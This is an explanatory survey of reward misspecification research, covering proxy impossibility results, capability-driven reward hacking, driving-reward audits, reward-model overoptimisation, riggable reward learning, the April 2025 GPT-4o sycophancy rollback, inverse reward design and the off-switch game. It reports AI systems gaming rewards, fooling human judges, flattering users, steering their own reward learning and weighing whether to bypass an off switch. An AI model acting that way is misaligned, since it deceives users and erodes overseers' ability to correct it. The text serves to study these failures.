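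Real neural networks fall between these cases. A network with fewer weights than its environment has states can express only a small subset of all possible policies, and the impossibility theorem doesn't cover such subsets. Skalse and colleagues describe one infinite set of policies for which an unhackable proxy exists and another for which none does, but they leave the general question open.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also derives the impossibility theorem from a more general one about agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world. Even if the reward is correct, an error in the model can make a worse policy look better. Such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and restricting the agent to a finite list of policies no longer guarantees that they can be avoided.

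### Proxies that leave something out

A hackable proxy may do its designers almost no harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) identify conditions under which the harm is severe. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but physical limits force trade-offs between them. The designers can include only some of the attributes in the proxy, and the agent keeps increasing the proxy's value for as long as it can.

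Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value of a situation is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. The designers reward only the sum of revenue and engagement, called the proxy return. As the system shifts resources towards these two, it might pass through a point where all four attributes are 5 and the total is 20, the highest possible. The proxy return there is only 10, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0. The proxy return and the total are then both about 14.1, which leaves the total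 lower than it was at the start.

The loss in this example stops growing once diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is typically true when each attribute has diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough. The result then holds wherever the system started, whichever attributes the designers chose and whatever algorithm they used. The weak point is the assumption that the agent optimises without limit, since a system that stopped halfway in the example would have benefited its owners.

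*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a related argument using an economic model of employees. If an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, the worker shifts effort towards those. The paper argues that the same will happen whenever a grader scores fewer aspects of an AI system's work than people care about, and that the problem will grow without bound as systems gain tools. The claim about growth depends on the assumption that the number of relevant aspects rises combinatorially with the number of tools, while evaluation effort rises at most in proportion. This is plausible, but the paper takes it as an axiom.

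### More capable agents can do worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens as agents trained on flawed rewards become more capable. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, and others measured the wrong thing or took measurements in too few places. They trained networks of different sizes on each flawed reward, with the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and then scored the resulting policies on the true reward.

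With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew larger. With four of those five, it fell suddenly at a particular network size, where the agent's behavior changed qualitatively. With the remaining four proxies, larger networks did no worse on the true reward.

The clearest case involves cars that merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp so that nobody on the highway had to brake. For example, if nine cars are on the highway and the tenth merges, all ten might travel at 85 km/h, for an average of 85. If the tenth car stays on the ramp, its passenger never gets to work, but the other nine might travel at 100, which raises the average to 90.

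Pan and colleagues also varied other aspects of capability. Longer training on Riverraid improved both the proxy and the true reward at first, then lowered the true reward. Finer control of acceleration in traffic and more frequent testing for infections had similar effects on the true reward but barely improved the proxy. In most cases the two rewards were positively correlated, even for the trained agents, so checking for a correlation would not have warned a designer of the problem.

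Monitoring didn't reliably solve the problem. Pan and colleagues tested several simple detectors designed to identify harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector had at least one task on which it ranked a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

These results show that improving an agent can make a flawed reward more harmful, but five out of nine is not an estimate of how often designers get rewards wrong, because Pan and colleagues put the flaws in deliberately. Some of their judgments also depend on whose goals count. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk, which is what they were rewarded for. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the treatment cost more, and they take the point of view of a patient who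 can't easily afford it.

### What experts wrote for self-driving cars

The rewards that experts have published are direct evidence of whether they write good ones. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals in robotics or machine learning. They studied ten in depth, usually corresponding with the papers' authors to fill in missing details. They devised the eight checks below. The first four identify faults in a reward function, and the last four give warnings.

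| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for ways of driving as well as for outcomes? | 13 of 19 clearly did |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk of a crash? | 9 of 9 accepted more than a drunk teenager's |
| Do trained agents exploit loopholes? | No blatant cases |
| Does it omit something that matters? | No count |
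| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
| Does the paper leave the problem only partly specified? | 9 of 10 |

The check on ranking compares a car that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions for which Knox and colleagues could do the calculation gave the crash a higher return.

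The check on risk adds a third episode, in which the car arrives safely. It asks how likely a safe arrival must be before driving is worth as much as staying parked. If $p$ is that probability and $G$ is the return, then

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes})$$

Suppose a reward function gives 0 for staying parked, 10 for arriving and −20 for crashing. The equation gives $p = 2/3$, so driving scores better on average than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in three. On a 10 km route, that means two complete trips and half of another for every crash, or one crash every 25 km. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, driving could still score better than staying parked with a crash rate about 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, so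 real-world standards don't apply to it.

Some of this has an innocent explanation, because a lenient crash penalty helps an agent practise. If the penalty is too harsh, an agent that can't yet drive may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to the proper level as the agent improves. None of the papers they examined in depth explicitly separated such temporary aids from the reward for the actual task.

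The study is strong evidence that experts often fail to write a reward that captures even an uncontroversial part of the goal, but weaker evidence that they can't. A few lines of arithmetic would have revealed the preference for crashing, and the designers were trying to train agents in simulators rather than to put cars on the road. The results fit Holtman's suspicion that researchers neglect reward design at least as well as they fit the idea that the task is beyond them. But even with the crash penalty fixed, the reward would still need to account for passengers' comfort, pedestrians' interests, local driving customs and much else. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from these manual checks, and considered it impractical to check for every kind of undesired behaviour by hand.

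### Checkable tasks and revised rewards

A reward written by hand works well enough in many narrow tasks, as OpenAI conceded in its post about the boat. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that, with some care, developers have usually avoided reward hacking in practice. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that most reported examples are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. For example, the boat's designers could have rewarded its finishing position, although an agent that never reached the finish would then have had little to learn from.

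The impossibility theorem only partly answers this. If a program can check everything the designers want, such as who has won a game of chess, the reward may rank policies just as they do, and the theorem permits that. But for many tasks, a program can check only part of what the designers want. A test can verify that code gives the right outputs on the cases it covers, but a language model may pass by writing code that works only on those cases. Skalse and colleagues also argue that a reward for any narrow task is hackable when compared with the full range of human values. But they add that some of the reversed rankings behind this conclusion hardly matter. For example, the reward for a robot learning to wash dishes would rank a policy that solves climate change below one that cleans the plates, but the robot is very unlikely to come across the first policy.

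Designers need to know how much they stand to lose, which hackability doesn't measure. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues that reward hacking should mean a fall in true reward below some threshold. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that a hackable proxy may lead to a policy that is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the result depends heavily on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. If its errors follow a normal distribution, where huge errors are extremely rare, choosing the highest-scoring options does little harm. If huge errors are more common than hugely valuable options, the very highest scores mostly reflect errors, and among them a higher score tends to mean a worse result. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language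 Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, optimizing a proxy harder either moves the true reward in one direction throughout or reverses its direction exactly once. Designers could then stop at the turning point if they could measure the true reward well enough to find that point.

Revising the reward has formal support too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modify their model so that people can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time rewarding the attributes for which a small improvement matters most. In the recommendation example, people would start with revenue and engagement, then switch to other attributes as diversity and well-being became scarce. This guarantees improvement as long as the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the reward, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. Without the assumption about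 waste, the best guaranteed outcome comes from switching the agent off immediately.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a reward repaired with human feedback can be unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. The proof compares only two policies, the best one under the repaired reward and a reference policy the designers already have. If the best policy beats the reference on the repaired reward, it is no worse than the reference on the true reward. This guarantee is much weaker than one covering every policy, but it may be the one designers want.

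Revision also requires designers to notice the failure before it does serious damage. The driving researchers revised their rewards until they were satisfied with their agents' behavior, but Knox and colleagues still found faults when they checked. They warn that trial and error can fit a reward to one algorithm and one length of training, and they suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer. The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found show how this could go wrong, since a reward that looked safe with a small network failed with a larger one.

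Marklund and colleagues consider what happens if designers give a highly capable agent a fixed reward for outcomes. Their baseline is a policy chosen in complete ignorance, such as an untrained network controlling a humanoid robot, which would probably fall over and lie there. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set at or below this baseline. Under their conditions, an agent that knows its environment well enough to maximise the reward will tend to produce such a result, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. They say their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. However, the argument assumes that the agent chooses the policy that earns the most reward, and training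 may not produce such an agent.

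## The simulated backflip and rewards learned from human judgements

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't define. Most viewers can tell a clean backflip from a clumsy one, but few could write a formula for the difference using joint angles and speeds. Designers can use this ability by asking people to judge examples of an agent's behaviour and then fitting a reward function to the judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works with modern neural networks and takes little human time. Developers have since used much the same method to train language models for tasks such as summarising texts and answering questions.

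### From comparisons to a reward

The method trains two networks side by side, a policy and a reward model. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to collect as much reward as possible. The reward at each step is whatever number the reward model outputs.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls it a tie or declines to compare them.
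3. A second training algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

The third process needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips and $\hat r$ is the reward model's output for an observation $o$ and an action $a$, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

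$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Suppose the reward model's outputs add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The formula then gives a 73 per cent probability that the person will choose the first clip. This probability depends only on the difference between the totals, as with the Elo ratings of two chess players. The penalty in training is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a surprising choice changes the model's weights more.

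Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. They also trained several reward models, averaged their outputs, and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, choosing pairs this way made the results worse.

### The backflip and the hand

A simulated robot learned from 900 human comparisons of video clips to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time. The judging took less than an hour, and the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function based on the robot's rotation, height and speed, and it produced a backflip that they considered much less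 elegant. This test of the two methods was informal, and the researchers judged the clips themselves, but it suggests that learning a reward can take less time and give better results than writing one, even when writing one is possible.

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched those trained on the real score on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro it did better than an agent trained by the same algorithm on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car.

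The method went wrong with another robot, which was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people judging the clips couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

Like the bin-tipping robot, this robot may have found its trick by trial and error, without any representation of its judges. The example shows that a learned reward captures what people approve of given what they can see. That was enough for a backflip, which is fully visible from the side. Someone comparing two long computer programs may see much less of what matters.

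### How far to trust a reward model

A reward model only approximates human judgements, even if every judgement is correct. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy is optimised harder for a high score from such a model. They needed to know the true reward at every stage, and collecting enough human judgements for that would have been very expensive. They therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold model, in place of people and defined its score as the true reward.

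Gao and colleagues used the gold model to score pairs of answers written by a language model, and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes $n$ answers to the same prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger $n$ means harder optimisation, though best-of-n sampling never changes the language model's weights.

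To put both methods on one scale, they measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the starting one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence does this by taking the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, and averaging it over the answers the new policy gives. For best-of-n sampling it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Gao and colleagues write $d$ for its square root, and found that the true reward, measured from a starting value of zero, closely follows

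$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The constant $a$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how quickly the gains turn into losses. As an illustration, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the true reward is 0.75 at $d = 1$, peaks at 1.0 at $d = 2$, falls back to 0.75 at $d = 3$ and returns to zero at $d = 4$, where the policy is no better than the one it started from. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout. With best-of-n sampling, it would take about 147 answers per prompt to reach the peak and about 24 million to lose the whole gain.

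Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it still held. For reinforcement learning a different formula fitted better:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The two methods have separate constants, so the values above don't carry over. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also describes methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. It measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to human ones.

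Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. If the errors and the true reward are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of each apparent gain is real, but the true reward still rises. Gao and colleagues think the decline mostly comes from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better there, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

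Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence, with about the same gap between proxy and true reward, whereas in the traffic and Riverraid experiments described earlier, larger networks often exploited a flawed reward more. But Gao and colleagues tried only those two policy sizes, and they warn that the law may break down for systems capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

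Designers who train on real human judgements have no gold model, so they must ask people again to find out whether the policy has passed its peak. The gold model's score is correct by definition, so the experiment also omits any difference between what people choose and what they want. A policy trained on human choices could therefore go wrong in ways these curves don't show.

### Small errors and large losses

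Designers usually check a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. A low error on that test may be a poor guide to the resulting policy, because the test measures the average error on one set of behaviour, and training the policy changes how the agent behaves.

Suppose 999 in every 1,000 of a language model's answers are sensible, with a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining answer is nonsense, with a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 10. The average error is 0.01, but a policy that maximises the score will write nonsense every time. Its *regret*, meaning the true reward it loses compared with the best available policy, is 1, the maximum in this example.

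A common safeguard, called regularisation, is to subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the score. The best policy $\pi$ under this penalty adjusts the starting policy $\pi_0$ as follows:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(y)/\lambda\big)$$

In the example, $\lambda = 1$ still gives a policy that writes nonsense 89 per cent of the time. At $\lambda = 2$ the figure falls to 8 per cent. A strong enough penalty prevents this failure, but how strong it must be depends on how large the reward model's worst errors are, which the designers don't know. A stronger penalty also limits how much the policy can improve where the reward model is right. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't yield more true reward at a given divergence, though they caution that this result may depend on their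 training settings.

Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved in 2023 that a policy trained on a learned reward can fail even though the fitted reward converges on the true one as the data grow. Their result, recounted in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), applies to reward functions that are weighted sums of known features, learned from comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model. A policy trained on a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the scores of options with little data, succeeds as long as the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour well enough. In the example above, a pessimistic reward model would give the nonsense a low score because its training data contained so little of it.

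### Fresh judgements

The most natural reply to these problems is that designers can keep updating the reward. If the policy starts to write nonsense, people will see it in the next batch of comparisons and mark it down. The argument that an agent trained on a fixed reward can't be trusted would then apply only if designers stopped checking the agent's output.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to continue while the policy learns. In one test, they collected human comparisons of clips only at the beginning of training, and the resulting reward models captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. People who judged clips throughout training would have seen those rallies and could have preferred other behavior.

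Gao and colleagues calculate how much refreshing the reward model might help. They assume that the constants in their law stay the same from round to round, and that distances add up. If designers cover a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model before each, the final true reward increases by

$$b\,d \log k$$

For example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ in the law for reinforcement learning, a single run to a distance of 7.4 brings the true reward back to about zero. Four runs, each covering a quarter of that distance, would bring it to about 5.1. Gao and colleagues didn't test the formula, and it must fail for very large $k$, since it would otherwise predict reward that grows without limit. The formula also leaves $a$ unchanged, so refreshing doesn't recover what the policy loses to noise in the proxy.

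More data help too, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak true reward depends on the number of comparisons $M$. They derived an upper limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of the possible answers are independent and normally distributed. The limit on the gain grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$$

where $K$ is the largest KL divergence the designers allow. If the gain followed this rule exactly and $K$ were large enough, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 would raise it by only 41 per cent. The rule also implies that designers should let the policy move further from its starting point only as fast as the logarithm of their data grows.

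Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted very well. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for their smallest proxy, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact shape. They haven't yet tested the rule with human judges or with a policy whose weights change in training.

### Agents that influence what they learn

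If people keep correcting the reward, a capable agent may have a reason to influence the corrections. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the parent's answer. Success as a banker earns a reward of 10 and success as a doctor earns 1.

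They simulated the choice on a small grid. Money lies one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and every move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. Until it asks a parent, the agent scores itself by the average of the two reward functions.

In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knows it. By the doctor's reward function, fetching the stethoscope would earn 0.9 and taking the money earns −0.1. The agent takes the money without asking anyone, because the average of the two reward functions gives it 4.9. In another version, the agent knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". It walks to the mother, hears the answer it already knew and comes back for the money, earning 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 by the banker's reward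 function, and the detour lowers the reward by the doctor's function as well.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choices can change which reward function it should expect to end up with. They prove that for any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that an agent following the best policy accepts a guaranteed loss by every one of them just to steer what it learns, as in the wasted trip.

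Ruling out rigging isn't quite enough. Suppose a coin toss decides which side the agent will play in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to be rewarded for its opponent's win instead. Either way, the chance that the reward will be for a white win is one half, so the process isn't riggable. The agent will still switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer *uninfluenceable* processes, in which the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change.

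Armstrong and colleagues show how to convert any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. Suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now. It can write its own, but it would gain nothing by doing so if it were told to maximise the reward that somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on. But designers would have to define "would have written" precisely and in advance, which brings back much of the difficulty of writing a reward. They conclude that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

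This is a serious objection to relying on fresh judgements, but it applies to agents that plan around how they will learn later. In the method that produced the backflip, each update to the policy uses the current reward model, so it doesn't directly reward the robot for influencing future comparisons. The robot hand shows that a policy can benefit from people's mistakes without any such plan.

### What a choice reveals about a preference

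Fresh judgements also can't correct an error that the judges keep making. To learn what people want from what they choose, a designer has to assume something about how their choices go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is the procedure, with all its biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

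$$p(R) = \pi$$

An office worker who always leaves the bin until it overflows may want an empty bin but be forgetful. She may also be perfectly rational and like overflowing bins, or hate them and be so irrational that she always does the worst thing by her own standards. All three descriptions fit her behaviour, however long someone watches her. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Their one-line proof defines a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.

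When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. The description of the worker as perfectly rational is about as short as any can be, because it needs only a list of what she does and the claim that she likes doing it. They conjecture that the true description, with all her particular biases, is longer, and they support this with evidence about human biases. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in any description also gives another of nearly the same length, so choosing the simplest description can't distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite. The whole argument depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language.

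Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning what people want. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Designers have to supply such assumptions too. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, assumes that a person's choices are correct apart from random slips. This works when people make random mistakes, but the judges who watched the robot hand all saw the same misleading picture. The formula has no term for a judge who has been fooled, so the reward model was trained as if the judges liked hands in front of the camera. More comparisons from the same angle would have reinforced that error.

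### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A mistake of this kind reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning eager to please. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

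OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful in many cases, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Both are the company's own explanations, and it describes the longer one as an early assessment. Neither reports an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the new signal, so it remains unclear exactly how much the buttons contributed.

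The checks before release didn't stop the update. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had gone into the reward, so it was poorly suited to catching a flaw in that feedback. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

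The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

Supporters of learned rewards can point out that people recognised the fault quickly, although nobody had written a definition of sycophancy into the tests, and that OpenAI could reverse it. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so many people used the model before OpenAI corrected it. The correction came from people who looked at the behaviour as a whole and disagreed with what the ratings suggested, not from collecting more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release based on such judgements even when the measurements look good. This should help with faults that careful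 testers can notice in conversation, but less with wrong answers that look right even to experts.

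## Inverse reward design and agents unsure of their reward

Some researchers give the agent several hypotheses about what people want and have it work out which is true. The agent's reward is then not fixed, as it would be if they fitted a single reward function to people's judgements.

### Dewey's value learners

The value learner that *Learning What to Value* proposes has a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each. At step $k$ it takes the action

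$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a_k) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and each $h$ is a complete history that might follow. The agent scores each history with every utility function $U$, weights each score by how probable $U$ would be given the whole history, and then averages over the histories.

Suppose the cleaning robot finds papers beside a desk. Recycling them is worth 1 if their owner has finished with them and −1 if she hasn't, and the robot considers the two equally likely. Leaving them is worth 0, which is also the average value of recycling them without asking. Asking her first subtracts 0.1, but it lets the robot recycle the papers only if she says yes, which is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average. An agent that evaluated every future using its present beliefs would have no reason to ask, because it would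 still value recycling at 0 after she said yes.

The designers have to supply $P(U \mid h)$, the rule that turns experience into beliefs about utility. A bad rule can give the agent a reason to steer its own learning, as in the rigging problem described earlier. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when this happens for some types of agent and constructed an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

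### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a rule that starts from the reward function the designers wrote. The rule assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. The written reward is therefore evidence of what they want in that environment, but may reveal nothing about what they want in others.

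In their model, a route $\xi$ has features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain. A reward function is a list of weights $w$, one per feature, and the reward for a route is $w^\top \phi(\xi)$, the sum of each feature times its weight. The designers wrote the weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$, but their true weights are $w^*$. If $\tilde\phi$ stands for the average features of the routes the robot would take in training under $\tilde w$, the probability of their writing $\tilde w$ is

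$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

A higher $\beta$ means more competent designers. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability that some weights $w$ are the true ones:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the prior, the robot's belief before it sees the written reward. $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designers could have written, so weights that would score any behaviour highly gain no advantage. Computing $Z(w)$ exactly is usually impractical, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

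Suppose the training environment contains no lava. Every route has a lava count of zero, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the exponentials. The robot may learn that its designers prefer dirt to grass, but the written reward gives it no evidence about lava, even if the designers left the lava weight at 0.

Uncertainty changes nothing if the robot then maximises the average reward. Say a target is worth 1 and each step costs 0.1. A short route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and a long route takes eight steps on dirt. The robot considers lava weights of −2, 0 and 2 equally likely. On average the short route is worth 0.6 and the long one 0.2, exactly as if lava were harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample some weights $w_i$ from its beliefs and choose the route with the best worst case:

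$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

The short route's worst case is −1.4 and the long route's is 0.2, so the robot takes the long route. "Inverse Reward Design" found that taking the worst case separately at each step was more robust in practice. The worst case also depends on which reward counts as zero, and measuring rewards relative to the average features of the training routes worked best.

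*Inverse Reward Design* tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, targets and lava. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava, while lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, it reliably avoided lava, entering it substantially less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally. Another version imitated specification gaming. Two sensors agreed throughout training, but at test time lava produced the reading for a target on one and the reading for grass on the other. The robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

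In a harder version, the robot observed each square as 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, with no feature for lava. The method worked about as well as before when the designers fitted their reward directly to these numbers. Every method did worse when the designers first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

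Because the caution is indiscriminate, a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designers further questions will be essential. The method also requires a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and information about which environment the designers had in mind. The racing boat found its lagoon during training, so inferring that the score had produced good behaviour in training would have taken it further from what its designers wanted. The method would have helped only if someone had specified that the designers were picturing a boat that went round the course.

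### The off-switch game

A robot that can consult people doesn't have to avoid everything unfamiliar. In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced the framework in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). That same year, they applied it to a robot that can disable its own off switch.

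In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +1 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −2.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2.
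- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- If the human knows the action's value and chooses well, letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

So the robot defers. In general, if $U$ is the action's value and $\pi(U)$ the probability that the human allows it, the incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U], 0\}$$

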